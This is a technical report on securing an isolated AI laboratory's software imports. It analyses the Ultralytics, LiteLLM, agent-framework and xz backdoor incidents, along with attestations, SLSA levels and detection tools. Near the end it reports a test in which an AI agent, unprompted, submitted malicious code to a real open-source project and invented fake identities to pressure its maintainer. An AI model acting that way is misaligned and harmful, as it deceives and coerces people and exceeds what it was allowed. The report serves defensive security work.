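If a laboratory's mirror had copied both PyPI and PyTorch's nightly index on 28 December and offered them to pip as one index, the attack would have succeeded at the entry stage, because pip would have chosen the malicious version, 3.0.0. Execution would have followed as soon as a researcher imported triton. The malware needed no further code or remote commands, so blocking them would have made no difference. It would then have collected the researcher's SSH keys.

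The air gap would have stopped it at the next stage, because lookups for h4ck.cfd could not have left the network. If only a firewall that blocks web traffic isolates a network, its DNS server may still forward unknown names to outside servers, and the keys would have leaked through those lookups. On a properly isolated network, the failed lookups would have appeared in the DNS server's logs.

The staging machine would have been in more danger than the training machines. Downloading the fake package did no harm by itself, but an operator who imported triton there to test it would have sent the machine's keys to the uploader.

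The malware had no local effect, but only because its author wanted data. Triton generates code that runs on graphics chips during training, so a fake version could have altered the calculations instead.

PyTorch's fix would have only partly reached this laboratory. The next synchronisation would have brought in the renamed dependency, but a mirror that never deletes old files would have kept both the fake package and the nightly builds that required it.

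## Checking who built and published a release

An operator can choose the right package name and index and still import malware, because the project's official release may be malicious. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that attackers publish most PyPI malware as new packages, often under look-alike names, and hope someone installs them. A few attackers instead get their code into a package that many people already use.

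Four attacks of this kind hit AI software between December 2024 and November 2026. The usual defence is to check a signed record of who built and published each release. That check exposes an attacker who has stolen an upload password, but it fails when the attacker controls the project's build pipeline.

### Two attacks on Ultralytics

Ultralytics publishes a popular package for detecting objects in images. It built its releases on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs, which can cache files from one run and reuse them in the next. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis*, an attacker tampered with the cache that the release build used. The build then combined clean source code with the attacker's files, and the result was published in December 2024 as version 8.3.41.

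The added code downloaded and ran a cryptocurrency miner, a program that uses the victim's processors to earn money for the attacker. The version stayed online for about twelve hours, until a user noticed that the package contained code missing from the repository. The maintainers then released 8.3.42 as a replacement, but they had not yet found the poisoned cache, so it contained the malicious code too. That version was online for about an hour. PyPI's analysis gives no download count for either version.

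Two days later, the attacker published versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, this time uploading them directly to PyPI with an API token, a long-lived password for publishing packages. Ultralytics probably no longer needed the token, because it had moved to a newer method called trusted publishing, but nobody had revoked it. The pipeline the attacker had already broken into could still read it.

### How trusted publishing works

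Trusted publishing replaces the stored token with an identity check at each release. The maintainer first tells PyPI which repository may publish the package and which workflow (a file of instructions for an automated job) in that repository may do it. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity statement that names the repository and the workflow. The workflow passes this statement to PyPI, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the names with the maintainer's entry. If both checks pass, PyPI issues an upload token that expires after 15 minutes.

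A thief who copies such a token has to use it almost immediately, whereas a stolen API token works until somebody revokes it. But adopting trusted publishing does not cancel a project's old API tokens. PyPI allows both methods because some build services don't support trusted publishing. After the Ultralytics attack, PyPI opened a task to deal with API tokens that go unused while a project releases through trusted publishing, since the owners can probably revoke those tokens safely.

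Trusted publishing does not protect against someone who controls the workflow, because PyPI still receives the correct identity statement, so it did not stop the first Ultralytics attack.

### What an attestation contains

PyPI began accepting provenance attestations in November 2024, about three weeks before the attack on Ultralytics. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source and build pipeline produced a file. PyPI's basic version is narrower, containing the file's name and hash, with a signature that identifies the workflow that published the file.

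The pipeline signs the attestation through Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source projects. Older signing systems rely on a permanent secret key, which an attacker can steal like an upload token. With Sigstore, the pipeline creates a new private key for signing each release and a matching public key for checking the signature. It sends the public key to Sigstore with an identity statement from GitHub. Sigstore checks the statement and issues a certificate, valid for ten minutes, that links the public key to that repository and workflow. The pipeline signs the attestation, and Sigstore records the signature and the time in a public log. The pipeline can then delete the private key.

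Almost everyone who checks an attestation does so after the certificate has expired, but the log entry shows that the signature was made during the ten minutes when the certificate was valid. Nobody can remove or alter an entry without being detected. Maintainers can also watch the log for signatures in their project's name that they did not make.

A program that verifies a wheel makes four comparisons:

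1. It calculates the hash of the wheel and compares it with the hash in the attestation.
2. It checks the signature with the public key in the certificate, and checks that Sigstore issued the certificate.
3. It checks that the log entry is genuine and that its time falls within the certificate's ten minutes.
4. It compares the repository and workflow in the certificate with the ones that the organisation expects for this package.

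Anyone with a GitHub account can pass the first three, since Sigstore issues certificates for any repository to the people who control it. The fourth needs a policy, which is a list, written beforehand, of packages and their expected publishers. The expected repository should come from the project's website or from earlier releases that the organisation already trusts. It should not come from the PyPI record of the release being checked, because an attacker who has taken over the project's PyPI account can register a different repository as its publisher.

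None of the four comparisons examines the code. Versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 of Ultralytics would have passed because they had genuine attestations from the project's own workflow. The attestations still helped the investigation, because PyPI could tell from them that the project's workflow had published the files. The malicious code therefore had to be either in the repository or in something the build added, which led investigators to the cache. The two later versions had no attestations, and no activity in the repository explained a new release. This revealed that they had been published with a stolen token.

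### The SLSA levels

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the pipeline that produced it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades pipelines on this trustworthiness, and RAND's security level 4 requires SLSA Level 3. SLSA's term for the record of how a package was built is "provenance".

| SLSA build level | What it requires | What an attacker can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
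| 1 | The project supplies provenance for the package | Write false provenance, since nobody has to sign it |
| 2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the provenance | Use one build to tamper with another |
| 3 | The build service also isolates builds from each other and keeps signing keys out of reach of the build's own steps | Change the source code or the release instructions, then obtain genuine provenance for the result |

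Level 3 would have prevented the first Ultralytics attack, because it requires a build service to stop one build from planting files in a cache that another build uses. However, an importer cannot tell the level from an ordinary PyPI attestation, which identifies the publisher but does not cover caches. The importer has to decide which build services meet Level 3 and then check that the provenance came from one of them. PyPI also accepts SLSA provenance, which can list the source code and other build inputs, but projects don't have to supply it.

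### LiteLLM and the compromised scanner

The next attack began with Trivy, a scanner from Aqua Security that searches software for known vulnerabilities and that many projects run automatically before each release. On 19 March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP replaced published versions of Trivy with malicious ones that stole passwords and tokens from build pipelines, according to HackerNoon's *I spent 48 hours responding to the litellm supply chain attack*. LiteLLM's pipeline installed the newest Trivy on every run. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* points out that the pipeline neither pinned a version nor checked a hash. It therefore ran the malicious scanner as soon as one was available, and the scanner found LiteLLM's PyPI token.

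On 24 March TeamPCP used the token to publish LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, both of which stole credentials. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of them. It estimated from the package's usual traffic that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations at the time fetched the newest version rather than a pinned one.

Accounts differ on how long the versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) gives about 40 minutes from the first upload at 10:39 UTC, but PyPI's timeline shows 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI runs the index, and its figure fits better with when the malware was discovered. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* puts the discovery at 11:48, about half an hour after the files would have gone offline by LiteLLM's account.

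A programming mistake exposed the malware. Version 1.82.8 contained a `.pth` file that ran the malware whenever Python started. The malware then started Python again, which ran another copy, and the copies multiplied until they crashed a machine at the company FutureSearch. Researchers there investigated the crash and found the cause. The attackers then flooded the public discussion with spam and used maintainers' accounts to close it. Thirteen users reported the package to PyPI, which blocked it 72 minutes after the first report. Malicious releases of telnyx, another Python package, stayed online for 3 hours and 42 minutes. PyPI traces them to the same Trivy compromise.

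The LiteLLM case is a good reason to pin the scanner's version on a staging machine too. It is also a reason to run the scanner where it can't read any passwords or tokens, since it doesn't need publishing access to scan a package.

Root's *litellm supply chain attack* notes that the malicious release had no attestation and no tag, the label that marks a version's source code in the repository. The missing tag was the more informative clue, because LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing only after this attack. Its genuine releases probably had no attestations either, so a policy that required one would have blocked every version.

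### LiteLLM's own pipeline turns out malware

LiteLLM rebuilt its release system after March. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* describes trusted publishing, separate repositories for testing and releasing, and signed container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. The project also planned to add SLSA provenance. These changes addressed the theft of an upload token, but in October 2026 the attacker targeted the people who controlled the pipeline.

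Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to 27 May, when somebody accidentally put the master key for an internal system into a public repository. The team soon noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. The system was an experimental tool that let AI agents propose changes to code on GitHub. To do this, it held a GitHub token that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all the owner's powers.

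On 10 October, the attacker used the master key to enter the tool and took the owner's token. GitHub had issued the token after the owner logged in with a second factor, such as a code from a phone, so the attacker did not need one. The attacker then used LiteLLM's own automated jobs to collect more secrets, including similar tokens from two engineers.

LiteLLM published packages through a dedicated releaser repository, which fetched the source code from elsewhere. The attacker first proposed a change that would make it fetch from a malicious repository, but could not get the required approvals. The attacker got around this with the owner's token, because an owner can switch the restrictions off. According to LiteLLM, the pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0 on 21 October.

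The release went online at about 11:40 UTC. The team learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI froze it at 13:23. The malicious container images stayed up for another hour because it was early morning in California and the team had to wake the people who could remove them. LiteLLM's accounts of the attack don't include a download count.

It is unclear whether version 1.107.0 carried an attestation, but it probably did, since PyPI's standard publishing tool for GitHub creates one automatically for projects that use trusted publishing. That attestation would have been genuine and would have named the releaser repository, where the publishing workflow ran. Checking for the releaser repository would therefore have let the malware through. Requiring LiteLLM's main code repository instead would have blocked it, along with every legitimate release from the same system.

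To catch the attack, a verifier would have needed to know where the releaser got the source code. SLSA provenance has a field for this, but even Level 3 does not require the list of inputs to be complete, so the list may omit code that a script downloads during the build. A Sigstore certificate also records the revision of the repository that ran the workflow. An importer with access to the releaser repository could have compared this revision with the one used for the previous release and seen that someone had changed where the source came from, though few organisations check a routine update that closely.

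LiteLLM's signatures on its container images gave no warning either. The project signed the images with a stored key, which it replaced on 23 October, and switched to Sigstore's short-lived keys in November. The switch removed a secret that someone could steal, but it would have made no difference on 21 October, because the project's real pipeline signed the images.

### Microsoft's agent-framework

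On 17 November 2026 someone published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building AI agents. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), a post for the security company Wiz, gives the upload times as 20:35 UTC for version 1.26.1 and 21:08 for 1.26.2. Both were gone by 21:30, and Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* gives the time as about 21:20. At least eight security companies had published reports by the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026), though it is unclear who noticed first.

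Nobody has published a count of the malicious downloads. The package normally gets about 190,000 downloads a month, or roughly 200 in 45 minutes, and some of those would have been for older versions. Read found that the address where the malware sent data had received at most 50 messages. A computer could send one each time Python started, so fewer than 50 victims may have lost data. But a single message could contain working keys to a company's cloud account.

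Microsoft has not explained how the attacker got in. Its *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* (Taylor, 2026) confirms that someone uploaded both versions without authorisation and that the malicious code was not in the repository. Microsoft nevertheless took the repository offline and said it would stay offline until the company was confident it was safe. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reported on 1 December that there was still no date for the repository's return.

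The evidence points to a direct upload. Read found no tag for version 1.26.1. Genuine releases consist of a wheel and a source distribution, and come out with a matching version of a companion package, agent-framework-core. Version 1.26.1 was only a wheel and still required version 1.26.0 of the companion. Someone with a stolen upload token could have published such a release. Another Microsoft package, durabletask, was compromised with a stolen PyPI token earlier in 2026, but Read has not linked the two cases. Alternatively, an attacker with access to the repository might have run a workflow from a temporary branch, which would leave the main code clean and might produce an attestation in Microsoft's name.

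An importer could have spotted these irregularities without cryptography by comparing the release with the previous one. If a package has always come with a tag and a source distribution, a new release with neither needs an explanation before it crosses the air gap. This check works even for packages that have never had attestations, but a careful attacker could imitate the usual pattern.

### Applying the policy to all nine releases

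The table applies one policy to the nine malicious versions: the release must have a valid attestation from the repository that normally publishes the package.

| Release | How it reached PyPI | Attestation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | The project's workflow, with a poisoned cache | Genuine | Accepted |
| Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | Direct upload with an old token | None | Rejected |
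| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | Direct upload with a stolen token | None | Rejected, probably along with earlier genuine versions |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | The project's pipeline, using a malicious repository | Unclear, probably genuine | Accepted if genuine |
| agent-framework 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 | Unclear, probably direct upload | Unclear; a direct upload would have none | Rejected if it has none |

The policy protects against stolen upload tokens but not against an attacker who controls the pipeline. It still makes an attack harder. In March, TeamPCP needed only one token to publish as LiteLLM. In October, the attacker needed an owner's account and spent eleven days inside LiteLLM's systems before the release. Nobody at LiteLLM noticed, but the team had more chances to.

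Many PyPI packages have no attestations, so an organisation can't apply the policy to everything it imports. A workable rule is to require an attestation from any package that has had one before. If a package's attestations stop, or name a new repository, the operator should hold the release until the project explains the change publicly.

### Two-person approval

LiteLLM normally required two accounts to publish a release, so that a single stolen account would not be enough. An authorised engineer started the release, and a special account locked to a physical device in the office approved it. Earlier in the week of the attack, the team had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker had tokens from two engineers and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

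The relaxed rule required two accounts, which one person can control. The original rule was much stronger because it required someone to be in the office with the device, and an attacker can't meet that requirement by stealing tokens over the internet. But GitHub approval rules don't stop an attacker who controls an account that can switch them off, and Jensen and Wang concede that the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax or remove the rule. They think the attacker preferred the engineers' tokens because changing the rule would have left conspicuous entries in the logs.

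An organisation with an isolated network can require two of its own staff to approve each import, using devices that never leave the building. A project's GitHub owner cannot remove this approval, and it protects against a dishonest operator or a stolen staff account. It does little against a release like LiteLLM 1.107.0, which has a valid signature, unless at least one of the two also checks something else, such as what changed since the last version.

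### Verifying inside an isolated network

A verifier behind an air gap can make all four comparisons without contacting PyPI or Sigstore. PyPI's attestation file includes the certificate, the signature and a signed copy of the log entry. This file is not part of the wheel, so the operator has to download it separately and carry both across the gap. The verifier also needs Sigstore's public keys and the organisation's policy.

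The keys and the policy must not come from the staging machine on the same day as the package. An attacker who controls that machine can supply a malicious wheel, a forged attestation and a false set of Sigstore keys that all match. The organisation should bring in the first set of keys by a separate route and keep it inside the isolated network. Sigstore occasionally replaces its keys, and signs the new list so that anyone with the old one can check it.

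A compromised staging machine could also omit an attestation, so that a malicious wheel looks like one of the many packages published without one. The policy inside the network therefore has to list which packages should have attestations, and the verifier has to treat a missing attestation for any of them as a failure.

Offline verification can't show that a release was found to be malicious after it was signed. The log entry permanently records the time of signing, so the December 2024 attestation for Ultralytics 8.3.41 is still valid. Before each transfer, an operator on the connected side should check whether PyPI has withdrawn any of the releases being transferred.

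### What the payloads could have done behind an air gap

All four payloads needed an outside connection. The Ultralytics code had to download its miner, so on an isolated network it would have failed at the third of the seven attack stages, fetching further code. If the attacker had packed the miner into the wheel, it would have wasted the laboratory's processor time but could not have sent out its work for payment.

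On an air-gapped training machine, the March version of LiteLLM would have collected passwords and keys but could not have sent them out. Its programming mistake, which made the program keep copying itself, could still have crashed the machine, a local effect the attackers never intended.

The October version contained a credential stealer and a backdoor for running further code. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the stealer took SSH keys, cloud credentials, saved browser passwords and the keys that LiteLLM stores for companies' language models, and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. An air gap would have blocked both the outgoing data and the attacker's commands.

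The agent-framework malware also requested new access tokens from Microsoft's cloud service, so replacing the stored passwords was not enough to lock the attacker out. It sent everything in a single web request to one fixed address, with no fallback, and did not retry if the request failed. It also marked the processes it started so that they would not run it again, to prevent the kind of runaway copying that had exposed the March attack on LiteLLM.

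As with torchtriton, an operator who tried out any of the three credential stealers on the staging machine could have lost every credential on it.

A mirror was fairly unlikely to copy a given release, because each was online only briefly. For a mirror that synchronises once a day at a random time, the chance is about 50% for Ultralytics 8.3.41, 11% for the March versions of LiteLLM, 7% for the October version and 3% for agent-framework. A three-day waiting period, which PyPI uses as its example, would have kept out all of them. Mirrors can keep files that PyPI has deleted, so Taylor tells agent-framework users to search their mirrors.

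## Judging the source code and its maintainers

Checking who published a release does not protect against a hostile maintainer. The best-documented case is xz Utils, a set of compression tools. In February 2024, one of its two maintainers published a version with a backdoor, a hidden way to take control of other people's servers. The project is written in C and isn't on PyPI, but Python uses its library, liblzma, to read `.xz` files. A laboratory imports a copy of it with nearly every Linux installation or container image.

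### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin had maintained xz for more than a decade, unpaid and mostly alone. On 29 October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless settings file for text editors, according to Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). More small patches followed, and they still look fine.

In April 2022, a stranger called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the mailing list that Tan's patches were taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four. Another stranger, Dennis Ens, joined in a month later. Collin replied that long-term mental health issues had limited the attention he could give xz, and that it was "an unpaid hobby project". Kumar accused Collin of choking the repository. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested handing part of the work to someone else. At the end of June, Collin wrote that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer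 already". The journalist Brian Krebs later noticed that many of the email addresses used to pressure Collin had never appeared anywhere else online, even in leaked data. Cox thinks they were probably fakes.

By the end of 2022, Tan could change the repository without anyone's approval, and by March 2023 Tan was building the releases. Tan also became the project's contact for OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds random input to open-source programs to find bugs. In June 2023, a newcomer called Hans Jansen contributed a feature that the backdoor would later need. Tan then asked Google to turn that feature off in its tests, saying it was incompatible with them. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) describes how an automated check labelled the request "ready to merge" because it came from a maintainer, and Google quickly accepted it.

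Very little of Tan's work was malicious. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) counts eight harmful commits (recorded changes to the code), all from 2024. Most of Tan's contributions were to documentation and translations, which kept Tan's name in the project's history without attracting much scrutiny.

### How the backdoor got into the library

Andres Freund, the Microsoft engineer who discovered the backdoor, explained most of how it worked in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). Tan had put the harmful code in the public repository, but the trigger for it was only in the release archives.

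The harmful code was in two new files in the test data folder. Developers need damaged and unusual files to test a compression library, and a reviewer can't read such files as text. One of Tan's files contained a scrambled script, and the other contained more scripts and compiled code. No test in version 5.6.0 used either file.

The trigger was in `build-to-host.m4`, a standard file that helps adapt a build to the machine it runs on. Many C projects include files like this in their release archives but not in their repositories. Tan put an altered copy in the archive for version 5.6.0, published on 24 February 2024. When someone built a Linux package from that archive, the attack went as follows:

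1. The altered file unscrambled the first test file and ran the script inside it.
2. That script cut pieces out of the second test file, threw away the filler between them, and unscrambled another script.
3. The new script checked that the machine was an ordinary 64-bit Linux PC and that the build was producing a package in the Debian or RPM format, which most Linux distributions use. Otherwise it stopped.
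4. If the checks passed, it extracted the compiled code and changed the build instructions so that the code became part of liblzma.

Someone who suspected the archive and compiled it by hand would have got a clean library, because of the check on the package format. Freund thinks the attacker added that check to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

### How the library took over the SSH server

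The target was sshd, the server program that lets people log in to a Linux machine over a network. It doesn't use xz itself, but Debian and several other distributions modify it to report to systemd, the program that manages services on Linux, when it has started. The systemd library they added for this loads liblzma, which brought Tan's code into sshd.

A program keeps a table of addresses for the functions it uses from libraries. When sshd starts, Linux fills in this table and then locks it. Jansen's feature, ifunc, lets a library run code before the table is locked, so that it can choose the fastest version of a function for the processor. The backdoor used that code to replace the table's address for `RSA_public_decrypt`, a function that sshd calls when it checks a login key, with the address of the attacker's code.

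After that, anyone with the attacker's private key could run any command on the machine with full privileges, without logging in. The backdoor ignored commands from everyone else, and ordinary logins still worked.

### Half a second

Freund develops the database PostgreSQL and did not claim to be a security researcher. On a Debian test system, SSH logins had started using a lot of processor time, and Valgrind, a tool for finding memory errors, was reporting problems in liblzma. Freund timed a login that was bound to fail. It took 0.299 seconds with the old version of the library and 0.807 seconds with the new one.

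When Freund started sshd by hand, the slowdown disappeared, because the backdoor stayed inactive if it found signs of a person at a terminal or of certain debugging tools. The delay returned when Freund started sshd with almost all its environment variables removed. Even printing the help text then took about half a second instead of a hundredth. Freund recorded which instructions the processor executed with the backdoor active and inactive, then looked for where the recordings diverged. The comparison led to code in liblzma that caused the delay by searching memory for the addresses it needed.

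Freund first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's package, but the same malicious line was in the project's own release archive. The distributions learned of the backdoor on 28 March, and Freund published the findings the next day. The backdoor would probably have stayed hidden longer if its search routine had been faster.

The attacker may also have been in a hurry. On 29 February a developer proposed that systemd stop loading liblzma, which would have cut the backdoor off from sshd. Systemd's maintainers accepted the change on 5 March. Four days later Tan released version 5.6.1, which changed the two test files to stop the Valgrind errors. Tan justified the change by saying the new files would be easier to reproduce.

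Collin then had to review everything Tan had contributed. His page about the incident, Tukaani's *xz backdoor*, dates the finished review notes and the clean releases to 29 May 2024. The person or group behind the name Tan has never been identified, according to Mastronardi's *Half a Second* (2026).

### Why the usual checks passed

The signatures on the archives were genuine. In a statement preserved by Openwall (2024), Collin confirmed that Tan had created and signed both backdoored releases. Collin also wrote in his review notes on Tukaani that the commits in the repository were unsigned but showed no evidence of forged names. An importer who required a signature from a known maintainer would have accepted both versions. Requiring an archive that an automated pipeline had built from the repository would have given more protection, because the altered build file was never in the repository.

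Ordinary code review could reveal little, because anyone reading the repository saw just two more unreadable files in a folder full of them. *Beneath the Mask* (Nealon, 2025) reports that Tan also accepted 24 of their own pull requests (proposed changes) without anyone else reviewing them.

Reviewers can miss readable changes too. In late February 2024, Tan added a small typo to a test program that the build uses to check for Landlock, a Linux feature for restricting what a program may do. The test program could no longer compile, so the build always treated Landlock as unavailable. The repository lists Collin as the committer, and Cox thinks Collin probably overlooked the typo.

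A waiting period of a few days would not have helped, because 34 days passed between the release of version 5.6.0 and Freund's public warning. Rebuilding the package from the same archive would have reproduced the backdoor.

### Archives that differ from the repository

Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 Debian packages that popular internet-facing servers depend on. Of these, 42 used a separate archive supplied by the maintainers, as xz did. Only 10 used the archive that the hosting platform generates directly from the repository, and the researchers could not tell where the code for the other 9 came from. This was a preliminary count of C-heavy server software, so the proportions for Python packages may be quite different.

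Maintainers usually have a good reason to publish a separate archive. Many C projects use Autoconf, a tool that generates a long configuration script, and including the script saves users from running the tool. An importer who lists the files that are in the archive but not in the repository will therefore find many legitimate ones. In the xz archive, `build-to-host.m4` was one of many extra files, and it had an ordinary name.

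To make the comparison useful, the reviewer therefore has to work out which tool each extra file came from and compare the file with that tool's own copy. This would have immediately revealed the malicious line in xz, which is not in the original `build-to-host.m4`. For a Python package, the reviewer can compare the source distribution with the tagged version in the repository. A user found the first Ultralytics attack by noticing a difference between the two.

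It is often easier to ignore the maintainers' archive, take the source code from the repository and generate the extra files locally. Arch Linux switched its xz package to this method on the day Freund alerted the distributions. Tan's test files would still have been in the source code, but nothing would have unpacked them. The method does not work for projects without a public repository, such as the mail server Postfix, whose maintainer refuses to share code before its release. An attacker could also put the trigger in the repository and hope that reviewers miss it, as they missed the Landlock typo.

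### Keeping test files away from the build

Compiling a library should not normally require its test data. In *Build Code is Still Code*, Pappas and Gazzillo (2026) propose development phase isolation, which gives each phase of a build its own permissions, so that the compiling phase can read source code but not test files.

Pappas and Gazzillo's prototype, Foreman, is 177 lines of Python. It runs each build phase separately and compares the files' last-opened times from before and after. Pappas and Gazzillo gave it the rule that xz's compiling phase must not touch the folder `tests/files/`, then built the backdoored version. Foreman printed two warnings, one for each of Tan's files, although it had no information about how the backdoor worked.

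The result is encouraging, but it comes from one attack the researchers already knew about. Someone has to write each project's permissions by hand, and they are easy to get wrong. The configuration phase of xz opens test files for legitimate reasons, so a rule against that would have caused dozens of false alarms. Foreman also reports violations only after they happen. A malicious build script could reset the recorded times, or an attacker could hide the payload in a folder that the compiler is supposed to read.

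An organisation that builds its own packages can enforce the same separation more simply by deleting the test data from the copy it compiles and running the tests in another copy. Some builds will fail without their test files, and an engineer then has to find out why.

### Software that searches for backdoors

*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool that looks for backdoors by comparing two versions of a program as they run. Lily feeds the new version many automatically generated inputs and records which kinds of request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm if an input produces a combination of requests that is unusual for the new version and that the old version does not produce for the same input.

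In ten-minute runs on 50 releases with planted backdoors, Lily found the backdoor 83% of the time. It raised false alarms in 4.3% of runs on 50 clean releases. The file server vsFTPd once had a real backdoor that opened when someone logged in with ":)" in the username. For that case, Lily reduced the code a reviewer had to check from 1,407 changed lines to seven suspicious ones.

Lily would probably have missed the xz backdoor, which Kokkonis and colleagues did not test. Automatically generated input can contain ":)" by chance, but not a message that only the holder of a private key can produce. The researchers acknowledge that checking for such a message can defeat the method, but argue that code the tool never reaches would itself attract attention. Unreached code was common in their own tests, which weakens this argument. On ordinary commits, the inputs reached only about 32% of the changed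 lines on average, mainly because the projects had given the tool limited access to their code.

Language models can compare compiled libraries directly. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 summarised the differences between a clean liblzma and the backdoored version 5.6.0, and correctly classified them as malicious. The smaller GPT-5 mini classified the same update as benign when it worked from its own summaries. The backdoor had been well known for more than a year by then, so the models may have recognised it from their training data.

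### What to look for in a project

| What to check | xz in early 2024 | A common innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of maintainers | Two, one of them the attacker | Many important projects have a single volunteer |
| Changes of control | A newcomer had taken over the releases and, in January, the website | A tired maintainer has found a successor |
| Opaque files | Two new test files that no test used | Compression and image libraries need strange samples |
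| Unexplained archive contents | An altered copy of a standard build file | Build tools generate extra files |

The number of maintainers is the easiest of these to measure, and it would have been misleading for xz. Although a lone volunteer is vulnerable to pressure, the attack worked by adding a second maintainer, Tan, which made the project look healthier on this measure.

Opaque files and unexplained archive contents are better signs of compromise because a reviewer can check whether a test uses the file, or whether a generated file matches the tool's own version. If nobody can explain the file or a change to it, the importer can leave the package out without deciding whether its maintainer is honest.

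### Whether these signs predict an attack

The most direct evidence comes from Nealon, who searched the contribution records of xz and 19 other projects for people who resembled Tan. One search found four people, out of 1,996 contributors, who had started to approve their own changes within two years of their first contribution. The other found four who had written more than 5% of a project's commits while being present for less than 20% of its history. Tan was in both groups, and Nealon found an innocent explanation for everyone else.

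One of the innocent contributors looked more suspicious than Tan. This person began approving their own changes after two months, compared with Tan's ten, and did so 43 times. They became the main maintainer of PCRE2, a text-searching library, after meeting the previous maintainer in person, but the contribution records don't show that meeting.

Each search raised four false alarms or fewer, but together they flagged somebody in four of the 19 other projects. At that rate, a laboratory that imports 500 packages would have to investigate about a hundred of them. Nealon also took the criteria from descriptions of the xz attack and adjusted the thresholds after seeing the first results, so finding Tan shows that the search works as intended but doesn't show that it would catch the next attacker.

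Reputation scores have a similar weakness. *ARMS* (2025), a proposal for rating contributors, notes that Tan had a recent account and a sparse public history. It recommends extra verification for such contributors, like review by a maintainer and smaller changes, rather than rejection. But Tan spent most of 2022 sending small changes to a maintainer for review, and Przymus and Durieux conclude that much of Tan's behaviour was hard to distinguish from a keen and capable volunteer's. A reputation score also cannot catch someone who steals a respected contributor's account.

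There is no good evidence that an importer can predict a compromise from how a project's contributors behave. A change of maintainer is still a sensible reason to read the next few releases more carefully, since any one project changes maintainers rarely enough for a reviewer to keep up.

The social manipulation in such an attack may also come to require less time and effort. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test of AI agents' hacking skills in which one agent, running Anthropic's model Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It then created fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting the code, much as Kumar and Ens had pressed Collin, but the maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to do this, although the institute had given it internet access and turned off some safety filters. All the incidents in the test took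 place within four days, while Tan's campaign lasted nearly two and a half years.

### The backdoor behind an air gap

On an isolated network, the xz backdoor would have completed the first two of the seven attack stages. Operators would have carried it in with a Linux update, and it would have run as soon as sshd started. The release archive contained all its code, so it didn't need to download more. To go further, it would have needed a connection from the attacker, which the air gap would have prevented. It didn't collect or change anything by itself, so the only effect would have been slower logins.

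The SSH backdoor could still have been useful to someone inside the network. Engineers often use SSH to move between machines on a training network, so an insider with the attacker's private key could have taken full control of every affected server within reach. Malware in another imported package could have carried the key and done this automatically, although anyone who examined that package might have found the key.

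With the same access, Tan could instead have made liblzma alter certain files, including training data, as it decompressed them.

### Where the affected versions remain

The backdoored releases reached the testing versions of Debian and Fedora but not their stable ones, and there is no evidence that anyone used the backdoor. But copies have survived in container images. *Persistent Risk* (August 2025), a report by the security company Binarly, found 12 affected Debian images still available on Docker Hub, the largest public collection of such images. The total was more than 35 when it included images that other people had built on top of those.

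Four of the derived images carried their publisher's newest tag, including two for OpenCV, a computer vision library. Binarly checked only Debian-based images and only a small part of Docker Hub, so the true number is probably higher. Nobody appears to have published a newer count in 2026. Debian declined to remove its images on the grounds that they are outdated, TechRadar reports in *Docker could still be hosting a whole load of potentially malicious images*. Binarly accepts that the practical risk is limited, since an attacker would need the private key and a network connection to an SSH server running in the container.

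An operator who searches existing images for xz versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 needs to read the whole version number, because Debian's emergency replacement is called `5.6.1+really5.4.5-1` but contains the older, clean code. A search by version can also miss a copy of liblzma that a build tool has bundled into another package. Binarly's free scanner, XZ.fail, doesn't depend on the version number because it looks for the suspicious ifunc code.

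## Inspecting packages and model files before import

Malicious code can carry a valid signature or come from a well-run project, so an organisation also has to inspect the files it imports. It can scan them automatically, run them in a sandbox (a disposable machine with nothing valuable on it), have people or language models read them, or delay the import in case somebody else finds a problem. Most published tests of these methods use mass-produced malware that steals passwords from anyone who installs it, so the results are a poor guide to how well the methods would detect an attack designed for one laboratory.

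### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a laboratory wants to import 10,000 packages, one of which is malicious. Its scanner detects 95% of malicious packages and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It will probably catch the malicious package, but it will also flag about 100 clean ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real.

A better detection rate hardly changes this, because even a scanner that missed nothing would raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. To make half the alarms real, the laboratory would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%.

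PyPI began scanning uploads for malware in 2020 and stopped two years later because the scans produced too many false alarms.

### Automatic scanners

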